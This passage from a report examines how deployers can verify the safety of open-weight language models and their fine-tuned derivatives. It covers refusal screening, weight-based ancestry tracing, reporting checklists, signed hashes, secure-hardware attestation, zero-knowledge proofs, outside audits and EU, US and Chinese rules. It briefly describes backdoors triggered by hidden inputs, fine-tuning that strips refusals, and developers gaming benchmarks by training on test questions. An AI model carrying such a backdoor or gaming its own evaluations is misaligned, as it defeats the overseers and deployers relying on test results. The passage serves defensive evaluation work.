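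A platform that saved money by grading with one small judge would get less reliable results, and could mistake a safer model for a less safe one. Han and Takahashi applied their safety correction to derivatives and used three judges to grade the answers. The judges agreed unanimously on only about 22% of the answers, and relying on a single judge sometimes turned an apparent improvement in safety into a decline.

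False alarms are also a problem. Suppose 2% of 2,000 daily uploads are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the safe models. The platform would flag 36 dangerous models and 98 safe ones every day. Its staff would have to examine 134 models a day by hand, or block many harmless ones.

Even careful testing would miss some dangers. Casper and colleagues note that the long supply chains of open-weight models give individual contributors more opportunity to introduce backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to see the behaviour. The platform also cannot know which system prompts and tools a deployer will add, and it has no access to copies that people keep on their own computers or share elsewhere.

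A short screening test is more realistic. Twenty prompts would almost certainly reveal a loss of refusals as large as the one Dombrowski and colleagues caused in an 8B Llama model with 50 safe examples. If a model complied with 14% of requests, the test would have about a 95% chance of catching it complying at least once. Screening 2,000 uploads a day would require only 40,000 answers. The platform would have to draw the prompts at random from a private collection, because people could otherwise train their models to refuse those twenty.

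Such a screen could warn deployers about copies that have lost most of their refusals, but a pass would be weak evidence of safety, because a model that complies with 1% of harmful requests would pass 82% of the time. The screen would also miss dangerous knowledge, which can only be detected with capability and tampering tests.

Those tests are too expensive to run on every derivative, but most derivatives of a model probably share its dangerous knowledge. Alibaba, or an outside tester, could therefore run the tests on the 271 original Qwen models instead of on 134,553 derivatives. Derivatives that someone had trained on new dangerous material would still need their own tests.

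Platforms could also test the most popular models first. Testing the 2,875 models that account for nearly half of all downloads would help many deployers. It would do less to prevent severe misuse, because an attacker needs only one copy of a dangerous model, however unpopular.

The large-scale checks that need the fewest resources so far examine documentation rather than behaviour. Laufer and colleagues could cover 1.86 million models because their dataset took up only about ten gigabytes. Han and Takahashi searched thousands of model cards but ran their benchmarks on only about two dozen models.

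### Tracing a model's ancestry from its weights

A deployer can apply an original model's test results to a derivative only if it knows which original the derivative came from. Hugging Face's family trees rely on uploaders to name the parent, and they may leave it out or name the wrong one. The weights can provide independent evidence. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights should be much closer to its parent's than to those of an unrelated model with the same architecture.

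Han and Takahashi, for example, measured how far one set of weights in each Llama derivative was from the same weights in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Five of the derivatives differed by 0.9% to 3.8%. The other two, Aegis-SFT-DPO and a coding model, each differed by 18.3%, as did the base model from which Meta had made the Instruct version. The makers of these two most likely started from the base model.

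If Aegis was fine-tuned from the base model, comparing it with Instruct wrongly suggests that fine-tuning made it much less safe. Aegis scored 14.2 points lower than Instruct on resisting harmful requests, but the base model scored 17.5 points lower than Instruct, so fine-tuning would have raised the score by about three points. A company deciding whether to use Aegis should still worry about its low score, but a researcher studying what fine-tuning does to safeguards would conclude that it slightly improved them in this case.

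A small distance between two models shows that they are related but not which came first. Laufer and colleagues cite research by Sclocchi and others that treats the order as a prediction problem and finds that models higher up a family tree tend to have larger weights. This tendency can suggest the order but not prove it. Merged models are harder to place because they have more than one parent, and compression adds rounding errors to the comparison.

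The method cannot detect the hidden heritage that Chae and colleagues describe, because a model trained only on another model's answers may not have similar weights. A deployer who suspects such a connection can try prompts known to defeat the other model's safeguards, though unrelated models may also fail on the same prompts.

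## Reporting standards and technical proof of test results

A deployer has to infer a model's ancestry from its weights only when the model's developer did not record it. Developers also leave the system prompt, grader and model version used in a test out of the model card, even though they know them. Better reporting could fill these gaps with little effort. It would not help a deployer who doubts that the reported facts are true, so researchers have proposed technical proofs of them.

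### What STREAM requires

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies before publishing their checklist, STREAM, which Reed and colleagues applied to three developers' reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out the checklist's 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Examples of what the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat the test concerns, the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, a sample question and answer |
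| Construction and grading | The number of questions, the scoring method, whether anyone compared an AI grader with human graders |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the methods used to get the model's best performance |
| Model performance | Average or maximum scores, uncertainty, the number of runs |
| Baseline | Human scores and how the testers recruited the people, or the reason for having none |
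| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have disproved it, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, any notable disagreements |

OpenAI did not disclose its thresholds for gpt-oss. To satisfy STREAM in full, it would have had to state which results would have changed its conclusion and whether it had set those thresholds in advance.

A developer may leave sensitive details out of the public report, but McCaslin and colleagues recommend that it share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Readers then have to trust that body, but they no longer rely on the developer's word alone.

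Filling in the checklist should take little effort, since the developer already has most of the information. McCaslin and colleagues supply a three-page template and sample answers, partly because developers write these reports under commercial deadlines. Checklists such as the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials have helped in other fields.

STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a report on a saturated benchmark could meet every criterion. It is also limited to chemical and biological benchmarks, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. Many of the criteria would also suit refusal tests, particularly those on graders and active safeguards. Those on human baselines would not, because how often people refuse harmful requests is a poor guide to how often a model should.

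### A safety card for open-weight models

Chae and colleagues designed their proposed safety card for models that other people will change and share. On the card, the developer names the base model and the exact checkpoint (the saved version of the weights) that training started from. The developer also names any model that wrote training examples, supplied answers to imitate or graded answers during training, and estimates how much of the data came from each. In another section, the developer lists the stages of safety training and states whether people or AI systems provided the feedback.

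These entries address the hidden heritage problem, but a deployer usually cannot check them against the weights and has to trust them.

The developer then describes how the model responded to direct harmful requests, paraphrased requests, role-play, escalating conversations and jailbreaks, and gives the number of prompts, the type of grader and the date. The developer also reports whether anyone has fine-tuned the model to get round its safeguards and, if so, the least effort that took. Few developers publish tampering tests, so a model card with this entry would be a considerable improvement.

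According to the card, the results apply only to one release and checkpoint. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card, and should at least repeat a few important safety tests. The original developer can hardly enforce this, but Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms could encourage it by giving well-documented models a badge or displaying them more prominently.

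The card's main weakness is that benchmark results are optional. Ancestry only suggests where a deployer should look for problems, though Chae and colleagues put it first because they think nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which systems shaped it. Their sample entry, "Refuses 95% of direct requests", includes the test size and the grader but not the questions, so nobody could rerun the test.

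### Whether longer forms lead to box-ticking

Critics of mandatory disclosure point to privacy notices and nutrition labels, which often fail to inform their intended readers. Long forms can also crowd out more useful information and favour large companies that can afford to complete them. Chae and colleagues reply that such notices are written for ordinary consumers, whereas model cards are for technically capable developers. They add that a form should contain only as much detail as its readers can use, and that weak voluntary reporting may lead governments to impose heavier rules.

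The reply works for a company with its own machine-learning staff. A small firm that downloads a chatbot may understand a safety card no better than its customers understand a privacy notice. The proposed card also has dozens of tick boxes, including one for "Resists role-play jailbreaks". A developer could tick that box after trying a single role-play prompt, and no later test would clearly prove the developer wrong.

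Chae and colleagues accept that developers may disclose selectively, and recommend outside audits and checks by platforms. They also argue that selective disclosure becomes harder when the card, the usage policy and the licence have to agree. This argument is less convincing, because a developer can make three documents consistent without testing anything. Replacing tick boxes with entries that an outsider could show to be false would be more effective. For example, "refused 190 of 200 role-play requests", with the requests attached, takes one line and gives a deployer a result to check.

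### Official guidance on benchmark tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, published a voluntary draft guide to automated benchmark tests in January 2026. The guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Its intended readers include deployers, developers and outside testers. NIST's earlier *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) outlines a standard for describing models and datasets and includes a template.

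In July 2026, nine countries and the European Union built on the benchmark draft with guidance for outside testers who use existing benchmarks. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), advises testers to keep full records of the model's answers and the grader's decisions. It also advises them to record the model version, hosting company, exact code version, prompts and settings, and to compare AI graders with human graders on a sample of answers.

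The guidance also addresses testers who adjust their prompts until a model does well. It suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, then 70–80% of the rest for adjustments, and reserving the other 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 400 questions, that leaves roughly 80 to 120 for the final score. If a model passes 90% of them, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the full set. The network calls this split a rule of thumb, since the aim is to have enough questions for each purpose. A deployer that reruns a published test without adjusting anything can use every question for the final score.

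Testers are also advised to compare some early results with the developer's published scores. A large difference may indicate a faulty chat template or damage from compression. CAISI checked its copy of GLM-5.2 this way. The method works only for abilities on which the developer has published a score.

However, the network's guidance excludes refusal tests, jailbreaks, the interpretation of results and most questions specific to agents. It is therefore more useful to someone measuring what a model knows than to a company checking whether its chatbot will refuse requests.

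NIST has since started to cover other kinds of test. In August 2026 it released a draft method for organisations designing their own evaluations, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). In November it released a draft on measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives a person with a task, with comments open until 22 February (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

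### What a deployer needs for a rerun

A deployer that wants to repeat a test also needs a way to confirm that it has the right files, which these forms do not require. Developers can provide one by publishing a hash of each file, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely.

| What the developer publishes | How the deployer uses it |
|---|---|
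| Hashes of the weights, tokenizer and chat template | Confirms that it has the files the developer tested |
| The test harness and its exact version | Runs the same code |
| The questions | Asks the same things and judges whether they are relevant |
| The system prompt and prompt templates | Presents the questions in the same way |
| Settings, such as temperature, length limits, number of attempts, serving software and numerical precision | Avoids differences unrelated to the weights |
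| The grader's version, instructions and agreement with human graders | Applies the same standard and sees how reliable it is |
| Raw outputs, meaning every answer and its grade | Finds out why its own score differs |

Neither STREAM nor the safety card includes hashes or complete raw outputs. The international guidance covers most of this list, but it recommends that testers keep the records and does not require them to publish any.

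Raw outputs are especially useful when two scores disagree. Suppose a developer reports 392 refusals out of 400, and a deployer finds 380. The deployer can run its own grader on the developer's answers. If it counts 380 refusals there too, the graders probably explain the difference. If it counts 392, the model is answering differently, and the deployer should look for a changed setting, template or weight file.

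Results will still differ slightly even if the test setups match. The network warns that answers can vary at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of how a hosting service groups requests. Developers should therefore publish results from several runs so that deployers can see how much variation is normal.

Raw outputs take up little storage. If each of 400 answers is 500 words long, the whole set is 200,000 words, or a little over one megabyte of text, while the weights of an eight-billion-weight model take up about 16,000 megabytes. The answers in which the model complied are harder to publish because they may contain dangerous instructions. In the example, a developer could withhold those eight answers, show them to an outside tester and publish the other 392.

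### Signed weights

Hashes protect a deployer only if they come from a source it trusts. Someone who can replace the weights on a download page can also replace the hash next to them. To make such a change detectable, the developer can sign a list of hashes with a private key that only it holds. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. Even for a large model, signing and checking take little computing power compared with running the model.

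A valid signature shows who released a file, but the file may still contain a backdoor or have weak refusals. The original's signature is not valid for a compressed or fine-tuned copy, because any change to the weights changes the hash.

The maker of a derivative could sign a record containing its parent's hash, its own hash and a description of the changes. The signature would prove who made the claim about the model's parent, though the claim could still be false. Chae and colleagues suggest signing model cards and passing ancestry information along automatically, but only as future work. Casper and colleagues list tracing where models come from as an unsolved problem.

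Compression is easier to check than fine-tuning. If the maker of a compressed copy publishes the tool, its version and all the settings, someone else can often compress the original model again and compare the result with the published copy. Community accounts such as lmstudio-community supply many popular compressed models, so they could help many deployers by publishing these details.

Hashes could also have settled one of METR's questions about gpt-oss. Before testing, OpenAI could have written down its thresholds for High capability, added a long random string to prevent guessing, and published a hash of the document. It could later have shown METR the document to confirm that nobody had changed the thresholds after seeing the results, without disclosing them to the public.

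### Certifying a test with secure hardware

A signature cannot show that a test took place or what score it gave. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. The processor can certify which program ran there, a kind of technical proof called attestation.

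Suppose a tester has 400 private questions and wants to publish a refusal rate for an open-weight model, using a machine that belongs to a cloud company. The process could work like this:

1. The tester publishes the code of its test harness and the hashes of the harness and the question file. It keeps the questions encrypted.
2. The cloud machine loads the harness into the protected area. The processor calculates the hash of the loaded program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
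3. The tester checks the signature and the hash. If they are correct, it sends the key to the questions over a connection that only the program inside can read.
4. The harness loads the weights and the grader and calculates their hashes.
5. It asks the questions, grades the answers and counts 392 refusals.
6. It writes a certificate containing the score, the settings and the hashes of the weights, questions and grader. The processor signs the certificate together with the hash of the harness.
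7. A deployer checks the signature, then compares the hash of the weights with its own copy and the hash of the harness with the published code.

If everything matches, the deployer knows that this harness gave its exact model a score of 98% on a fixed set of questions. The deployer has not seen the questions and does not need to trust the cloud company's account of the test.

Most of the extra computing comes from encrypting data as it enters and leaves the protected area. Even if this doubled the running time, a test of 400 questions would still cost little to run. Preparation probably costs more, because someone has to build a harness that works without outside services, and independent experts have to read the code. A certificate for a program that nobody has examined proves very little. A model the size of GLM-5.2 also needs a protected area that spans several processors.

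*Attestable Audits* acknowledges that the deployer still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The paper cites research on BadRAM, a practical attack that targets protected areas by tricking the processor into using the same physical memory under two different addresses. Such attacks are a greater concern when the person who wants a good score also has physical access to the machine.

Attestation cannot prove that the test was good. If the grader mistakes harmful answers for refusals, the hardware will certify the wrong score. A developer can also certify several versions of a model and publish only the best certificate, which will be genuine even if luck raised the score. Testers could prevent this by recording every run in a public log before they know its result.

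When the weights, questions and grader are all public, a deployer learns more from rerunning the test than from an attestation, because the deployer can read the model's answers. Attestation is more useful when something has to stay private. For example, OpenAI could have certified the scores of its altered biology version of gpt-oss without releasing that version. Outsiders would have known that the published scores were real, but not whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous. Attestation could also help customers of a hosting service, who never see the weight files and so cannot check their hashes.

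### Zero-knowledge proofs of benchmark scores

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing all the numbers that went into it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to benchmarks. zkSNARKs are zero-knowledge proofs that are short and quick to check. Unlike attestation, the method does not depend on a hardware manufacturer.

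The developer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its private weights, which prevents it from switching models later. It then runs the model on public questions and produces a proof that each output came from those weights. It publishes the proofs with the overall score, and anyone can check them without seeing the weights. South and colleagues demonstrated this on a sample of real models. They say the method can work for any standard neural network, with computing needs that vary by model.

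The computation these proofs require is the main obstacle to using them for large language models. A model with eight billion weights performs roughly one multiplication per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. A 500-token answer takes about four trillion multiplications, and a test with 400 such answers takes 1.6 quadrillion. Proving that a multiplication was correct takes far more computation than doing it. If each answer took ten minutes to prove, proving the whole test would take almost three days on one machine.

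Testers could reduce the work by proving only a sample of the answers. The developer would commit to all 400 answers, and someone else would then pick 40 at random for proof. If the developer had falsified 20 of the 400, the sample would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. But a developer that falsified only four answers, enough to raise a score from 97% to 98%, would escape detection about 66% of the time.

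The method also suits closed models better than open ones. South and colleagues assume that the weights are private and the test questions are public. A deployer of an open-weight model already has the weights and can rerun a public test at the ordinary cost of using the model, but often the deployer does not have the questions.

### Private questions

Keeping questions private stops developers from training on them, but it also stops deployers from rerunning the test. Scale AI and CAISI (now abbreviated CAISSI) faced this choice with DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry with both legitimate and harmful uses. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's policy head Max Fenkell says that models overfit to widely distributed tests, so withholding the data makes the results trustworthy.

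Scale tested about 30 models on DualChem. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question might have harmful uses, it usually answered. A company choosing a model would want to see some of those questions, because a refusal to explain ordinary chemistry could make the product useless. As Reed and colleagues argue, a tester can publish one example and still keep most of the benefit of secrecy.

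To test a closed model, an outsider usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers. A tester can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so the developer never sees the questions. Even then, deployers cannot repeat the test, but there are three main ways to give them some assurance about the results.

One option is for testers to publish their questions after use. A tester could write 400 new questions every three months, publish a hash of the set, run the tests, and then release the questions with all the answers. Deployers could check each result a little late, and the hash would show that nobody had replaced any questions after the test. Later models might train on the released questions, but the tester would already be using new ones.

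Writing good questions takes a lot of expert work. Experts selected DualChem's questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Replacing the whole set every quarter would take 2,400 new questions a year. The sets would also differ in difficulty, but testers can correct for that by running the same few older open-weight models on every new set.

Evaluators can reduce the expense by releasing only a quarter of the questions, chosen at random, and keeping the rest for later models. If a new model refuses 98% of the released requests but only 85% of the private ones, its developer probably trained it on the released requests or very similar ones. Neither approach is suitable for questions about making biological weapons, which would be dangerous to publish at any time.

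Secure hardware could let a tester evaluate a deployer's fine-tuned copy of a model without revealing the test questions. The tester would send the encrypted questions to the deployer's own protected machine, which would run the test and return only a score. The score would measure how that particular copy performs, which no model card can do. But the deployer could not see which requests its model had answered, so after a poor score it would not know how to fix the problem. The tester would also have to limit the number of runs, since anyone who sees enough scores can use them to fit a model to the test.

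The remaining option is to rely on a trusted tester. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that runs models on datasets kept out of training, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Experts can contribute questions, and model providers can submit models and see how they compare with others. Individuals and organisations can both take part, so a company might be able to submit its own fine-tuned copy. The programme begins with models that handle images and text, and its first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. It does not yet help a company that needs a refusal rate.

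CAISI has much more experience testing for dangerous capabilities. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often on models that developers had supplied with weaker safeguards or none. It can also test in classified settings. In March it began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If these methods work, CAISI could let other testers use its private questions without revealing them, and a deployer would no longer have to rely on a single organisation's result.

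## Outside audits and legal duties

A trusted tester can give a deployer a score, but it usually can't find out which other tests the developer ran or what the developer did with the results. Finding that out requires reading the company's records and questioning its staff. Few developers of open-weight models arrange any outside assessment. When the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies, it found no mention of external evaluators for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Z.ai told the institute it had worked with CAICT, a research body under China's industry ministry. Z.ai also said it had given outside evaluators a version of its model without refusal training or filters, and that they could publish without its approval once the model was released.

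### What an outside assessment can certify

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work: evaluations in which other organisations run their own tests, reviews of OpenAI's methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on realistic tasks. In an audit, the assessor also sees internal records and talks to employees.

| Depth of assessment | What it could certify about an open release | What it leaves open |
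|---|---|---|
| Methodology review | The tests suited the threat the developer described | Whether the scores are right |
| Rerun of tests | The released files give the stated scores | Unreported tests, training data, private altered versions |
| Audit of people and records | Which versions the developer tested, whether it left out results, when it set its thresholds | How derivatives will behave |

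METR's review of gpt-oss was a methodology review. OpenAI says it chose this form because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for large-scale adversarial fine-tuning. This is a good reason not to repeat the training, but a weaker one not to repeat the tests, since OpenAI could have let reviewers test the fine-tuned model it already had.

An auditor could also have checked the content and date of the thresholds that OpenAI said it had registered internally. For any open-weight release, an auditor could search the training data for HarmBench prompts and count how many versions the developer tested before choosing one, which nobody can do from the weights.

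METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an example of an assessment based on deeper access. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. The report assesses companies rather than models. A deployer could use such a report to judge whether a developer's safety practices are sound in general, but it would still need evidence about the particular model it downloads.

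### Payment, scope and the right to publish

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result, but an assessor may still go easy on a company that it hopes will hire it again. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this conflict of interest to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. They prefer the example of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began when more than 20 business owners founded a joint association to inspect steam boilers. A similar joint fund for open-weight models could collect money from deployers as well as developers, so that no developer would choose and pay its own assessor.

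Evaluators that refuse payment from AI companies can still have other ties to them. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR takes no money from AI companies but discloses that free access to their models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its own people have close personal relationships with AI company employees. Accenture, which Anthropic chose in September 2026 to place evaluators inside the company, also has a business promoting Anthropic's tools. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports a complaint that some evaluators are too close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so a rule against all such ties would leave very few qualified assessors.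 Disclosure is more realistic and lets readers judge each tie for themselves.

Developers also have a lot of control over the scope of outside audits. *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September 2026. In them, OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, and requires that it include the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. By that standard, "refuses 98% of harmful requests" is incomplete. For an open release, the developer should at least add whether the claim covers copies that others have fine-tuned.

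OpenAI wants assessors to judge whether its evidence holds up, check whether its teams followed the conditions they had set themselves, and test whether safeguards survive jailbreaks. These are sensible questions, but the agreements OpenAI signed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire leave it with considerable control over how they are answered. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to, and that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. However, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and evaluation data among the materials OpenAI will share, which no one can get by downloading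 a model's weights.

The right to publish matters most when a finding is unfavourable. Sample contracts in OpenAI's 2025 post require assessors to get written approval before they publish work based on unreleased models. Apollo's terms are better. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how removals affect its conclusions. It can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

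Such contracts do not bind a tester who downloads public weights, but they cover anything the developer keeps private. An assessor who tested OpenAI's altered biology version of gpt-oss under these terms would need permission to publish the results. One of the sample contracts lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. By then, most deployers will have moved on to newer models.

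### Why timing matters more for open weights

If an assessor finds a serious flaw after release, a developer can fix or withdraw a closed model but cannot recall the copies of an open-weight one. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that turned out after release to be able to generate child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely.

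The same article criticises DeepSeek for releasing its V3.2 model without reporting any safety tests. It says V3.2 is probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but warns that a developer who skips testing will not notice when a later model is.

Outside assessors rarely get enough time even with closed models. SecureBio had agreed to spend five business days testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but received four, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. OpenAI can keep testing Astra and change it after release, but the developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, or ten business days, which is half the minimum that AEF-1 suggests.

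Under OpenAI's principles, developers would get time to fix a problem before an assessor discloses it. That works for open weights only if the developer also postpones the release. After release, delaying disclosure mostly harms deployers, who could otherwise add a filter or switch to another model while they wait for a new version.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even testing the final version before release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise during training and internal use. A company that downloads the model is less exposed to those risks. But an assessor present during training can also see what data the model was trained on and which test results led to changes, which are much harder to reconstruct afterwards.

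### What the EU requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers ("providers" in the Act) of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give companies that build on their models information about those models' abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and must not charge for it, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* adds that a licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or requires extra permission above a certain number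 of users. Meta's Llama licence has such a user limit, but the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences do not.

The exemption removes the duties that would help a deployer most. A company that builds on a closed model is legally entitled to information about the model's limits, but the Act does not entitle a company that builds on an exempt open-weight model to any safety results, even though it has the weights. The training data summary is unlikely to be detailed enough to show whether the training data included a particular benchmark.

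Models with "systemic risk" lose the exemption. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model falls into this class by default if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also add a model trained with less computation. The developer of a model in this class must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

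The number of operations used to train a model is roughly six times the number of weights it uses per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. With the developers' published figures, this formula gives the following estimates.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Share of the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 380% |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 68% |
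| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 33% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 30% |

The four Chinese models fall below the threshold because they use only a small part of their weights for each token. OpenAI's card gives 2.1 million processor-hours for gpt-oss-120b, or about 30% of the threshold if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. These estimates omit some later training and the generation of synthetic training data, both of which can count toward the threshold, and newer models may be larger. Still, GLM-5.2, which came after GLM-5, matched a leading closed model from four months earlier on hacking tasks, so a model can be dangerous while far below the threshold. The only model in the table that exceeds the threshold, Llama 3.1 405B, was released before the duties began, and Meta has until August 2027 to comply.

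The Act also does little about modified models. Someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek V3, that threshold would be about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens could easily remove its refusals and takes about 2.2 × 10^19 operations, or one 50,000th of the threshold.

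Developers of systemic-risk models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their legal duties. The code requires qualified outside evaluators unless the model has already been proven comparably safe to an existing model, or the developer cannot find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. A problem with comparing models this way, as with other comparative safety arguments, is that the baseline can shift. Evaluators should get enough time and access, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, which all release open-weight models, have signed the code, but Meta declined to in 2025.

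The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security and independent external evaluations, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate training data summaries. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also received requests, though the Commission did not name the recipients and a request does not imply a violation.

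A Commission spokesman said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For an open-weight model, a recall could only stop the developer and law-abiding companies in the EU from offering it. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, so it cannot examine every release in advance (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission has also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

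### State laws in the US

According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, California's SB 53 requires certain developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its most extensive duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new frontier model, but they don't have to use any.

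SB 53 covers OpenAI, Google and Meta because of their size and their most powerful models. But gpt-oss was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, as were all five models in the table above, so the law probably does not require a report on any of them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large frontier developers and requires them to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours.

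In September 2026, California passed two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors rather than developers. From 2029, anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must register with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work, have interests that would reasonably impair their judgment, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company in the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. Organisations can also apply for a higher, state-recognised status.

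Developers do not have to commission an audit, but doing so may reduce their liability if their AI causes harm. Days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and to consider placing state-recognised auditors inside leading AI companies. A covered audit examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The registration rule probably does not apply to a researcher who downloads a model and measures its refusals, because that work does not examine a company's internal controls.

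NPR reported in September 2026 that no law required developers to use outside evaluators, although Illinois's SB 315 may be an exception. That month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia made a voluntary pledge to the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Several of these companies develop open-weight models.

### China's rules and the gaps between jurisdictions

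*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. The measures concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and pay less attention to testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. TC260-003, a Chinese technical standard from 2024, does set a pass mark for refusals. A service should refuse at least 95% of a bank of 500 or more questions that it ought not to answer, and no more than 5% of questions that it ought to answer.

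The standard is meant for services offered to the public in China. A developer can meet it with filters that are not part of the downloaded weights. A pass is therefore weak evidence of the downloaded model's safety, particularly since many of the forbidden questions concern politics rather than weapons or hacking.

| Rules | Open-weight developers they reach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Any developer offering a general-purpose model in the EU, including Chinese ones | Exempt open-source developers owe deployers no safety documentation |
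| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP or designated models | Many strong models that need less compute |
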